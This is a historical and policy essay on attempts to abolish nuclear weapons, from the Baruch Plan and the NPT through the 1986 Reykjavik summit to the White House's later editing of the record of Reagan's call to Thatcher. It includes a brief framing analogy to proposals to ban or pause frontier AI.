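# Efforts to abolish nuclear weapons, from the Reykjavik summit to the prohibition treaty, and what they suggest about banning frontier AI

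## What abolition means, and the arrangements it would replace

Nuclear abolition means eliminating all nuclear weapons. It differs from arms control, in which states agree to hold fewer weapons, or fewer of a certain kind, and keep the rest. Most nuclear diplomacy has been arms control, but there have been several serious attempts at abolition since 1986: the summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik, the long effort to hold governments to the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Global Zero campaign, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW, or prohibition treaty).

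Over the same period the world's stockpile of nuclear warheads fell by more than 80 per cent. Yet nine states still have nuclear weapons, and none of them has joined the prohibition treaty. Why limits succeeded but elimination did not is relevant both to nuclear policy and to calls to ban or pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A ban or pause would also require rival states to forgo a technology that each may fear leaving to the others.

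### Warheads, delivery systems and the count

A nuclear weapon needs a warhead, which is the explosive device, and a delivery system to carry it to the target. The main long-range delivery systems are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), ballistic missiles launched from submarines, and heavy bombers. Specialists call these long-range weapons "strategic" and shorter-range ones "non-strategic" or "tactical". The Minuteman III, the ICBM now in American service, has a range of about 13,000 kilometres. Some missiles carry several warheads, each of which can strike a separate target.

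Most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about the size of their arsenals. The standard figures are estimates that researchers base on official reports, observation of each state's forces, and calculations of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has probably produced. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally at the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The estimate for January 2026 is 12,187. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), breaks that total down by country and by status. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads would first need preparation, such as fitting components and loading on to a launcher. Retired warheads have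 left military service and await dismantlement.

| State | First test | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
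| Pakistan | 1998 | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | none confirmed | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| **World** | | **4,012** | **5,733** | **2,442** | **12,187** |

Russia and the United States hold almost 86 per cent of the total. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, ready for use at short notice, and nearly all of these are Russian or American.

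The great majority of the fall in warhead numbers since 1986 came in the 1990s, as Kristensen and colleagues point out, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements. The total is still falling, by 54 warheads between January 2025 and January 2026, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired. The number available for use (deployed and stored together) rose by 131 over the same year, to 9,745. That increase deserves some caution because Russia accounts for 91 of the 131, and Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian change largely to their own reassessment of its non-strategic forces. The remaining 40 reflect estimated growth in China, India and North Korea. Still, 2025 was the ninth year in a row in which the usable total rose, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals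 Grow* (2026).

The table also leaves out the materials that were hardest to make, which are not destroyed when a warhead is dismantled. The United States keeps nearly 20,000 plutonium cores at its Pantex plant in Texas, and perhaps 4,000 uranium components from the second stage of thermonuclear weapons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. An abolition agreement would have to deal with these as well as the 5,042 intact American warheads.

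### Deterrence, at home and for allies

The main argument for keeping nuclear weapons is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) said the approach he had inherited rested on "the promise of retaliation", and credited it with preventing nuclear war for more than three decades. That claim is hard to verify because nobody can observe what would have happened without the threat.

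For the threat to work, a state must still have usable weapons after absorbing an attack. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Kristensen and Korda write that the wish to preserve it is perhaps the most important motive for the modernisation programmes under way in all nine nuclear-armed states. States usually rely on submarines for this capability because they are hard to find. Britain keeps at least one of its four missile submarines on patrol at all times, with about 40 warheads on board. Missiles in fixed silos are more exposed. One incoming missile with several independently targeted warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so a government that expects such an attack may come under pressure to fire its missiles before it loses them. For decades, Russia and the United States have given this danger as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert.

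Deterrence does not require tens of thousands of warheads. Kristensen and colleagues observe that no nuclear-armed state other than Russia and the United States currently sees a need for more than a few hundred. A government that believes in deterrence can therefore accept very deep cuts, provided that its remaining weapons would survive a first strike. But to accept zero, it would first have to conclude that something else could replace the threat of nuclear retaliation, or that the threat was no longer needed.

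Abolition would also affect countries beyond the nine nuclear-armed states, because many rely on extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's promise to use its weapons, if need be, to defend an ally. The most visible case is nuclear sharing in NATO. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 bombs at six or seven airbases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. American forces retain custody of the bombs, but some host countries train their own crews and equip their own aircraft to deliver them. Many other allies host no nuclear weapons and rely on the promise alone.

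Such a promise is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on oneself, since the protector would be risking its own cities for someone else's. In 2025, some allies that had begun to doubt it looked for a second protector. After the second Trump administration cast doubt on the American commitment, Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, said he wanted to discuss nuclear sharing with France and Britain. In July, France and Britain declared that their nuclear forces, while independent, "can be coordinated" against extreme threats to Europe. Outside Europe, Pakistan signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia in September. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that its nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, though he also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were not on the pact's radar. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts 42 countries, some nuclear-armed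 and the others their allies, that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence.

### Limits and elimination

Treaties, habits and deterrent threats of this kind together form a managed regime, which limits nuclear danger while leaving the weapons in place. The 2010 New START treaty, for example, capped the deployed strategic forces of Russia and the United States until it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia appears to have stayed under the cap partly by loading fewer warheads on its submarine missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 704 of the roughly 928 warheads assigned to those missiles are deployed. The rest are in storage, which the treaty allowed.

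States can also exceed a limit by a fair amount without much effect. The British government said in 2010 that it would reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads. The stockpile apparently stayed at about 225, and in 2021 a later government raised the ceiling to 260. An extra 45 warheads make little difference in a world with 12,000, but in a world that had agreed on zero they would make their owner the only nuclear power. The danger of breakout, in which a state leaves a limit or ban and builds weapons before others can respond, also grows as the agreed number falls.

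Governments tried to eliminate nuclear weapons before they tried to limit them. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over the most important atomic facilities and materials worldwide, with punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which a ban on possessing, producing and using the bomb would come first, enforcement measures would follow, and the veto would remain. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side changed its position over the next six months. The United States would not give up its bombs before controls existed, and the Soviet Union would not accept the controls. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan at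 the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

A better sequence probably would not have rescued the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko judged some forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*).

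### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s five states had the bomb, and diplomats turned to stopping its spread. The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI* counts 191 current parties, which the treaty divides into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could not join and keep their arsenals.

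The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out the bargain in a few articles. The nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others acquire them (Article I). The other parties agree not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (Article III). In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear energy, with access to equipment and information (Article IV), and receive a promise about disarmament.

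That promise is Article VI, a single sentence in which each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and "nuclear disarmament". Each party also undertakes to pursue negotiations on "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control", which would cover conventional forces too.

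Article VI obliges every party to negotiate, including those with nothing to disarm. The phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, and the article sets no date for disarmament. It also names no forum, sets no order of steps, and creates no body to judge whether parties are negotiating in good faith. Article III, by contrast, required the original non-nuclear parties to begin talks on inspection within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and their agreements had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The other parties cannot add a timetable to Article VI on their own, because any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

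Article VI, whose wording is vague, came from the non-nuclear states' fear "of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", a phrase from the American documents that Burr (2018) collected for the National Security Archive in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. Washington and Moscow backed Mexican proposals on disarmament because they wanted the non-nuclear states to sign. Lawyers still disagree about what the article requires, and *The Meaning of Article VI*, which applies the rules of treaty interpretation to it, starts from the premise that its exact scope is uncertain. Governments have argued over the article at the treaty's review conferences, normally held every five years.

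### Missile defence: the ABM Treaty and SDI

The outcome of the Reykjavik summit depended on one more arrangement, the limits on missile defence. If deterrence depends on retaliation, a state that can shoot down incoming missiles weakens its rival's deterrent and gives the rival reason to build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this logic in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each accepted a limit of two defended areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and neither could build a nationwide defence. According to the commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country thereby left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. In Article V they also agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on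 mobile launchers on land.

Reagan wanted to escape from this mutual exposure. In March 1983 he announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to develop defences against ballistic missiles, some of them in space. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). The United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing an operable system, according to a note by editors at George Mason University to Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983). The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

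In the mid-1980s, though, neither government knew how the research would turn out, and the legal position was in dispute. On the stricter reading, Article V barred the development and testing of any space-based defence, whatever its technology. Supporters of a looser reading pointed to an agreed statement attached to the treaty, under which the parties would discuss limits on future systems "based on other physical principles", and argued that the parties could develop such systems in the meantime. The two governments had not settled how far SDI research could go when Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986.

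## The Reykjavik summit, October 1986

### Gorbachev's plan of January 1986

On 14 January 1986, nine months before the summit, Gorbachev sent Reagan a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999, and he announced it publicly the next day. Soviet leaders had called for abolition before, but this plan had stages and dates. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), which draws on declassified papers from both governments, describes three stages. The United States and the Soviet Union would begin by halving their strategic weapons over five to eight years and eliminating medium-range weapons in Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would stop testing and eliminate their tactical weapons. From 1995 they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons. Gorbachev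 also wanted a ban on space weapons and strict observance of the ABM Treaty, so the plan was incompatible with SDI as Reagan conceived it.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had ordered a draft of the plan in 1985 with the support of Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister. Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev later wrote that the drafters put the chance of American acceptance close to zero. They expected that a refusal would strengthen their negotiating position and give them a propaganda success. If the Americans did accept, Akhromeyev reasoned, the Soviet Union could "make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons". The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018), calls the military's proposal a "diversionary dead end". Gorbachev, however, thought Reagan might accept. He also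 found the plan useful because his generals could hardly object to deep cuts after proposing total elimination themselves.

Many American officials also thought the plan was propaganda. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Reagan that Gorbachev was using the president's own vision of a nuclear-free world "as bait to stop SDI". Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, did not want to make a new move until Moscow had answered earlier American proposals. According to George Shultz, the secretary of state, Weinberger's assistant secretary Richard Perle opposed even discussing a reply at the National Security Council, because he feared Reagan would then order his staff to work out how to eliminate nuclear weapons.

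Reagan liked the plan. His adviser Paul Nitze recalled that the president first asked why they should wait until 2000. In his diary for 3 February, Reagan wrote that some colleagues "wanted to tag it as publicity stunt" and that he had said no. In his formal reply on 22 February, he called the proposals "significant and positive" and endorsed the goal. But he offered to begin with only the 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons and the elimination of medium-range missiles, and he linked further nuclear cuts to reductions in conventional forces in Europe. American negotiators in Geneva had instructions to "reject any idea of negotiations on future steps or phases". Gorbachev, who had waited more than five weeks for an answer, concluded that Washington had never taken his plan seriously.

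### What Washington expected

In September Gorbachev suggested that he and Reagan meet briefly, in Iceland or London, to revive the stalled arms talks. They had already agreed to hold full summits in Washington and Moscow, and the Americans treated the Iceland meeting as preparation for the first. In a speech on 7 October, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 120-123 from FCO 82-1724* (2023), Reagan called it a "pre-summit planning session".

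Reagan's advisers took the same view in private. Shultz (1986), in *Reykjavik*, a memo to the president, recommended seeking progress "but no agreements per se", and assured him that the Soviets were "largely talking from our script". Sestanovich (1986), a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, worried mainly in *The Iceland Pre-Summit* that the early date might suggest Moscow could extract concessions in return for a summit. A few days later he predicted that Reagan would have to "smoke" Gorbachev out during the talks. Poindexter, the national security adviser, came somewhat closer to predicting what happened. In *Your Meetings with Gorbachev in Reykjavik*, he told Reagan that Gorbachev wanted to define one or more arms control agreements to be completed later. Even so, the schedule in Reagan's briefing book gave the first morning mainly to human rights and regional conflicts.

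Gorbachev was preparing for a different kind of meeting, and on 4 October he told his aides that their theme was "the liquidation of nuclear weapons". His reasons were partly economic. He said that without compromises the Soviet Union would have to enter another round of the arms race and would lose it, because "we are presently at the limit of our capabilities". Blanton and Savranskaya point out in *Reykjavik* that he also brought Akhromeyev, who had authority to negotiate for the military, whereas the American team included no senior officer.

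### Three sessions at Hofdi House

The leaders met at Hofdi House, on the Reykjavik waterfront, on 11 and 12 October. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists three rounds of talks before the final round on Sunday afternoon, with experts working overnight.

Gorbachev presented his whole package on the first morning, according to the White House's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Reykjavik* (1986). He proposed to halve strategic arms, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried the Americans. He also offered to eliminate Soviet and American medium-range missiles in Europe, drop his demand that British and French forces count towards the total, and accept on-site inspections. In return, he wanted both countries to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and to keep research and testing on space weapons inside laboratories during that time.

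Reagan found the package encouraging except on missile defence. He proposed replacing the ABM Treaty with one that would let each country test defences with the other's observers present. If the tests succeeded, the country that developed the system would have to share it, and both would eliminate their ballistic missiles before either deployed it. He said he wanted the defence because nobody could guarantee that "a madman like Hitler" would not build nuclear weapons in future.

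In the afternoon Reagan and Gorbachev argued over how to reduce their arsenals. Reagan read out a set of ceilings, including one of 4,500 ballistic missile warheads, about half the Soviet level. Gorbachev thought that ceilings and sub-ceilings had bogged down the negotiators in Geneva for years. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he handed Reagan a sheet of data on both arsenals and proposed cutting every category on it in half. Reagan said the idea was interesting, but he feared that equal percentage cuts would leave the Soviet Union ahead. They agreed to refer the matter to their experts.

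Reagan also repeated his offer to share SDI. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously when the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. Giving away American high technology, he said, would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would abandon the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. He probably meant this, but Blanton and Savranskaya write that no one in his cabinet believed the United States could or would share SDI.

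The experts, under Nitze and Akhromeyev, agreed overnight on the principle of 50 per cent cuts but made little progress on the rest. On Sunday morning Gorbachev made another concession, offering to reduce Soviet medium-range missiles in Asia to 100 warheads as well as remove all those in Europe. Reagan accepted. By lunchtime on the scheduled last day, the two governments had settled the outlines of two large agreements. But Gorbachev insisted that everything formed one package, and they had not agreed on the ABM Treaty. They decided to meet again that afternoon while Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, looked for wording both sides could accept.

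### The two final texts

The Soviets presented their written position at the start of the final session, in reply to a first American draft. The Americans wrote their last version during an hour's break and adopted much of the Soviet language, including the ten-year promise not to leave the treaty. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986) prints both sides' texts.

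| | Soviet text | Final US text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years, strict observance | The same |
| Work on missile defence | No testing of space components in space; laboratory research and testing allowed | "research, development and testing, which are permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
| First five years, to 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | The same |
| Next five years, to 1996 | Eliminate the remaining strategic offensive arms | Eliminate all remaining offensive ballistic missiles |
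| After ten years | Nothing in the text; Gorbachev offered to add talks on "mutually acceptable solutions" | Either side may deploy defences unless the two agree otherwise |

The American and Soviet texts covered different weapons in the second five years, and neither would have abolished nuclear weapons. The American text covered offensive ballistic missiles of every range but no bombers, so both countries could have kept nuclear bombs and cruise missiles after 1996. The Soviet text covered strategic offensive arms, which included heavy bombers but only long-range missiles. Both countries could have kept battlefield weapons under it, and a separate agreement would have dealt with medium-range missiles.

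The day before, Reagan had defended his distinction between ballistic missiles and bombers by arguing that a missile arrives within minutes and can't be recalled, while a bomber is slow and has to get past air defences. Gorbachev had asked what would happen if the missiles were eliminated but nuclear-armed bombers were still flying. On Sunday, Reagan did not insist on the distinction. He said he had received a message during the break that the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles. Shultz suggested naming both categories, and Gorbachev thought they could settle the matter in the drafting.

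The American text restricted testing only by reference to the ABM Treaty, whose meaning was in dispute. A government that read the treaty loosely could sign the text and still develop and test weapons in space. Gorbachev noticed that the word "laboratories" was gone and asked whether the Americans had left it out on purpose. Reagan confirmed that they had. He said the two sides disagreed about what the treaty allowed and that their negotiators in Geneva would have to decide.

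The disagreement about what would follow the ten years was narrower than it looked. Shultz at first thought the Soviet text would keep both countries in the ABM Treaty indefinitely. Gorbachev told him that after ten years the two sides could exercise all their rights, which included withdrawal on six months' notice, and Shultz said this helped. So the United States could eventually have deployed SDI under either text. The American text gave permission for deployment in advance, while Gorbachev wanted the two governments to negotiate first and saw no reason to "sign on blindly to SDI" in 1986.

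### "Let's do it"

The discussion of categories led to the most famous exchange of the summit, of which there are two records. The State Department's *Cold War* (1986) reproduces the American notes. FBIS's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks Part 4* (1993) is the US government's translation of the Soviet record, which a Moscow journal published after the Cold War.

In the American notes, Reagan asked whether Gorbachev meant they would reduce all nuclear weapons over the two five-year periods, including cruise missiles and battlefield weapons. He said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." In the Soviet record, Reagan asked more precisely whether all nuclear explosive devices would be gone by the end of the two periods, and Gorbachev answered that they could list all those weapons.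 In both versions, Reagan then proposed that the negotiators in Geneva draft a treaty for Gorbachev to sign in the United States, and Gorbachev agreed.

The two records agree, which matters because American officials soon played the exchange down. When a Soviet official quoted from it later that month, the American side replied that the leaders had discussed the idea but that the United States had "never formally tabled" it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Dispute Reagan's Iceland Position* (1986). This was correct, since no written American proposal for the second five years went beyond ballistic missiles. But it left out that the president had raised the idea himself and said he was content with it.

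### The break over "laboratory"

Gorbachev immediately turned to the ABM Treaty, and the two sides did not return to abolition as a separate subject in that session. He said he could not do without the word "laboratory", and that if the Americans intended to observe the treaty strictly, they should be willing to say so in writing. Reagan replied that research begins in a laboratory but that eventually "you must go outdoors" to try out the results. He had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and he would not confine it to the laboratory.

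Both men then argued that conceding would hurt them at home. Reagan said that his old supporters on the right were already "kicking his brains out" and accepting the word would hurt him badly. Gorbachev said that if he returned to Moscow having allowed tests in space, people would call him a fool (*durak* in the American notes, "a fool and irresponsible leader" in the Soviet version). Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but that this was a matter of principle. Reagan thought they should not lose the agreement over one word.

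Near the end, Gorbachev offered to sign "in two minutes" if the Americans would accept a ban on testing in space. This was possibly a smaller demand than he had made earlier in the session, when he told Reagan that SDI tests must not take place in the atmosphere or in space. His own text prohibited testing space components "in space" but did not clearly settle what either country could do in the air or on a test range. Neither leader addressed this discrepancy. By 30 October, after the summit had ended, Gorbachev was ready to allow tests in the air and on the ground.

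The American notes end with polite regards to Nancy Reagan. The Soviet record ends more sharply, with Reagan telling Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway", and Gorbachev replying that he had done everything he could, if not more. But in *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) compared the two sides' transcripts of all the sessions and found differences of wording and detail but no direct contradictions.

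### Insurance or a shield for a first strike

At Reykjavik, Reagan argued for SDI as protection in a world that had already given up its missiles, which was not the usual case for missile defence. Someone might rebuild them in secret, and he compared a defence to the gas masks that people keep even after a ban on chemical weapons. He usually had in mind a madman in some other country, though he also told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union might want to build new missiles after ten years. He could not see how SDI would threaten anyone. If the missiles were gone before the United States deployed its defences, there would be nothing to strike first with. He imagined that he and Gorbachev would return to Iceland in 1996, each with his country's last missile, and give "a tremendous party for the whole world".

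Gorbachev was thinking about the ten years during which the two countries would disarm. A missile defence that could not stop thousands of missiles might stop the few that survived a surprise attack, and every cut in Soviet forces would reduce the number that survived. If the United States tested its system in space during those years, it could be ready to deploy it when Soviet retaliation was weakest. Some Soviet officials also feared that lasers in orbit could strike targets on the ground, although Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist in Gorbachev's delegation, thought this extremely difficult and not worth the cost.

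Gorbachev's fear of SDI seems inconsistent with his statement to Reagan on the first afternoon that it was "not of military concern". Soviet scientists had advised him that they could defeat it cheaply with decoys and additional warheads, and Blanton and Savranskaya ask why he was so worried. The fear made more sense for a future without missiles than for 1986, because decoys and warheads need missiles to carry them, and the agreement under discussion would have abolished the missiles. A defence that the Soviet Union could ignore while it had a large arsenal might have become dangerous once it had none.

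Reagan's offer to share the technology would have answered this concern if Gorbachev had been able to rely on it. Georgi Arbatov, one of the Soviet experts, had told Nitze during the overnight talks that making deep cuts while the Americans went on developing SDI would require "an exceptional level of trust", and that the Soviet side could not agree to it. Savranskaya and Blanton treat this remark as the epitaph of the summit. Arbatov was responding to an offer the Americans made before the leaders exchanged their final texts, but his objection applied equally to the last offer. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its weapons on a schedule in exchange for assurances about what a later American president would do with a working shield.

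Whether Reagan lost much less by refusing than he would have by accepting depends on how the laboratory limit would have affected SDI. Gorbachev said that ten years of laboratory work "ought to be enough". Pentagon officials thought even discussing limits was dangerous. A passage signed "Cap", Weinberger's nickname, in Ikle's *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* says that defining what SDI could not do would injure it, "probably fatally". Reagan believed the research was going so well that it would take less than ten years.

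The technical evidence supports Gorbachev's position. Fred Hoffman, a defence analyst who had led an outside study of SDI for the Pentagon, advised in 1986 that a defence of the whole country was "very distant in terms of time", and he proved right. A ten-year ban on tests in space would probably have delayed little that was close to working. The political risk was more serious. Hoffman also thought that SDI was unlikely to outlast Reagan's administration unless it adopted a more modest goal, and a programme that vulnerable might not have survived a formal promise to confine it to the laboratory. The restriction would probably have harmed Reagan, who had staked his reputation on SDI, more than it harmed the engineers' work.

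### How near the two sides came

Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters that evening that the leaders had reached "extremely important potential agreements" (Los Angeles Times, *Shultz Text*). Savranskaya and Blanton go further and write that the two leaders almost achieved a deal to abolish nuclear weapons. Their view is understandable, since Reagan and Gorbachev had both said yes to abolition in the same room before a disagreement over one word ended the talks.

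Reagan and Gorbachev were closer to some agreements than to others. They had largely agreed to halve strategic arms and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, and only the link to SDI held these agreements up. They were fairly close to a short text on eliminating either strategic arms or ballistic missiles by 1996. They had exchanged only a few sentences about abolishing all nuclear weapons, and intended to let negotiators write the treaty. Even if Reagan had agreed to confine SDI testing to the laboratory, or Gorbachev had dropped that demand, most of the work on abolition would have remained.

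None of the written proposals on strategic arms and the ABM Treaty provided for verification, though the leaders agreed on the principle. Gorbachev promised that once real disarmament began, the Soviets would want inspection "three times more than the U.S. side". Yet Blanton and Savranskaya note that the American military's objections to on-site inspection delayed the treaty on strategic arms until 1991, long after Moscow had become willing. That treaty only reduced the arsenals. An agreement to eliminate them would have had to account for every warhead, including the small battlefield weapons that Reagan had just added to the list.

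Conventional forces were a larger omission. NATO relied on American nuclear weapons partly to offset the Soviet advantage in troops and tanks, an advantage Akhromeyev had hoped to exploit. Reagan's staff had warned him in February that conventional forces with the same deterrent effect would cost more than the nuclear weapons they replaced. He said on the first afternoon that "we needed to tackle conventional weapons too". Yet he and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years without discussing how many divisions either side would keep in Europe or who would pay for additional Western ones.

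Reagan and Gorbachev also had no plan for the other nuclear powers. Gorbachev's January proposal would have brought in Britain, France and China from 1990. At Reykjavik he set the British and French forces aside, which made the agreement on missiles in Europe easier to reach but left those forces outside any timetable. Reagan imagined that the two of them would announce what they had done and ask others to join. If the others had declined, the two largest nuclear powers would have disarmed by 1996 while three smaller ones kept their weapons. Very likely, neither government would have completed the last cuts on those terms.

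Some participants thought more time would have helped. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, regretted advising Nancy Reagan to stay home, because with her there the president might have been willing to stay another day or two. Max Kampelman, the chief American negotiator in Geneva, said in an interview printed with Blanton and Savranskaya's article that two or three more hours would have been useful. Given how far Gorbachev moved within three weeks, a few more hours might well have produced a compromise on testing, but they could not have produced an abolition treaty. The likely result would have been a signed commitment to eliminate strategic arms or ballistic missiles in ten years, with negotiators instructed to work out the rest. Both leaders would then have had to defend it to governments and allies who had not known they were going to discuss it.

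## How Washington and its allies dropped the Reykjavik proposal

### The call to Thatcher

Reagan telephoned Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, on 13 October, the day after the summit. *Presidential phone call to PM Thatcher*, a memo from Cobb to Poindexter, included talking points on a proposed agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons in ten years, for use "if raised".

Accounts of what Reagan told Thatcher in their call differ. Peter Sommer, the American notetaker, drafted a record. Alton Keel of the National Security Council (NSC) staff then changed it substantially with Poindexter's approval, although neither Keel nor Poindexter had taken part in the call. Charles Powell, an aide to Thatcher, kept a separate British record. The National Security Archive compared the records in a release for the summit's fortieth anniversary. *البيت الأبيض تراجع سرا عن التزام ريغان بالتخلص من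 الأسلحة النووية* (2026), a report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, describes its findings.

| Record | Writer | What Reagan said he had offered to eliminate |
|---|---|---|
| American draft | Sommer | After the first 50 per cent cut, the other 50 per cent of all kinds of nuclear weapons |
| Official American record | Sommer, edited by Keel | After the first 50 per cent cut, the other 50 per cent of ballistic missiles |
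| British record | Powell | All American and Soviet nuclear weapons, over ten years |

Reagan almost certainly told Thatcher that he had proposed to abolish American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The official American record became public in 2010 and the British one in 2015, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *No.10 record of conversation* calls them impossible to reconcile on this point. Sommer's draft largely settles the matter because it agrees with Powell's record, and two notetakers working for different governments are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

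Keel may have thought he was correcting a slip, since the written American offer at Reykjavik had covered only ballistic missiles. But his version replaced the president's words with the ones his advisers wished he had used. According to Shorouk News, Reagan's team also failed to get London to make the same changes. The National Security Archive's *The Reykjavik Summit 40 Years Later* (2026) calls all this an attempt to edit abolition out of the historical record, which seems fair.

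### Poindexter's case against zero in ten years

On 16 October, in *Why We Can't Commit to Eliminating All Nuclear Weapons Within 10 Years*, Poindexter advised Reagan to make no further public comments endorsing abolition within a decade. He conceded that the idea "did come up in Iceland" and that Reagan might feel committed to it, but recommended that he return to the written offer on ballistic missiles and describe total elimination only as a long-term goal.

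His main argument concerned conventional forces. Under the written offer, the United States could keep up to half its existing strategic forces, in bombers and cruise missiles, as well as nuclear artillery and nuclear bombs for its fighter aircraft. These weapons would be adequate for retaliation. They would also affect a conventional land war, because troops and tanks massed for a breakthrough are a good nuclear target. As long as NATO had some nuclear weapons, Soviet commanders would have to keep their forces spread out, and NATO's smaller armies would have a better chance of stopping them.

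Poindexter thought that eliminating all nuclear weapons would return Europe to the situation on the eve of the Second World War, when peace depended on how an aggressor judged the strength of the opposing armies. He doubted that NATO could strengthen its forces enough in ten years. He also thought the allies would resent the expense if it only replaced the risk of nuclear war with the risk of "an equally devastating high-tech replay of WW II."

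Poindexter also argued that confirming the Soviet Union had destroyed its ballistic missiles would be difficult, but "child's play" compared with confirming that it had no nuclear weapons. A mistake would also have worse consequences, because a state that revealed a secret stockpile in a disarmed world could coerce the United States. For simplicity, he left out the British, French and Chinese arsenals and countries that might build their own, such as India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, though including them would have strengthened his case.

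According to the memo, Thatcher told Reagan during the telephone call that without nuclear weapons the Soviets could "just sweep across Europe", and that total elimination was the policy of Neil Kinnock, leader of the opposition Labour Party. She considered elimination tantamount to surrender. These objections make little sense as a reply to an offer limited to ballistic missiles, so Poindexter's private memo undermines the official record of the call, which he had approved.

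Poindexter wrote at the top of the memo that the "President read and agreed" at 9.30 that morning. This is Poindexter's account, but Reagan's later conduct is consistent with it. The White House had already changed his national address on the summit to focus on ballistic missiles. Fakti.bg's *October 11, 1986* quotes Reagan saying, in a speech after the meeting, that the United States had proposed to eliminate all ballistic missiles by 1996.

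The State Department also put the date 16 October on a second version of the American notes of the summit's last session. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) calls a second version unusual and suggests it may show American concern about how people would later interpret the summit. The published American notes still contain Reagan's remark about eliminating all nuclear weapons.

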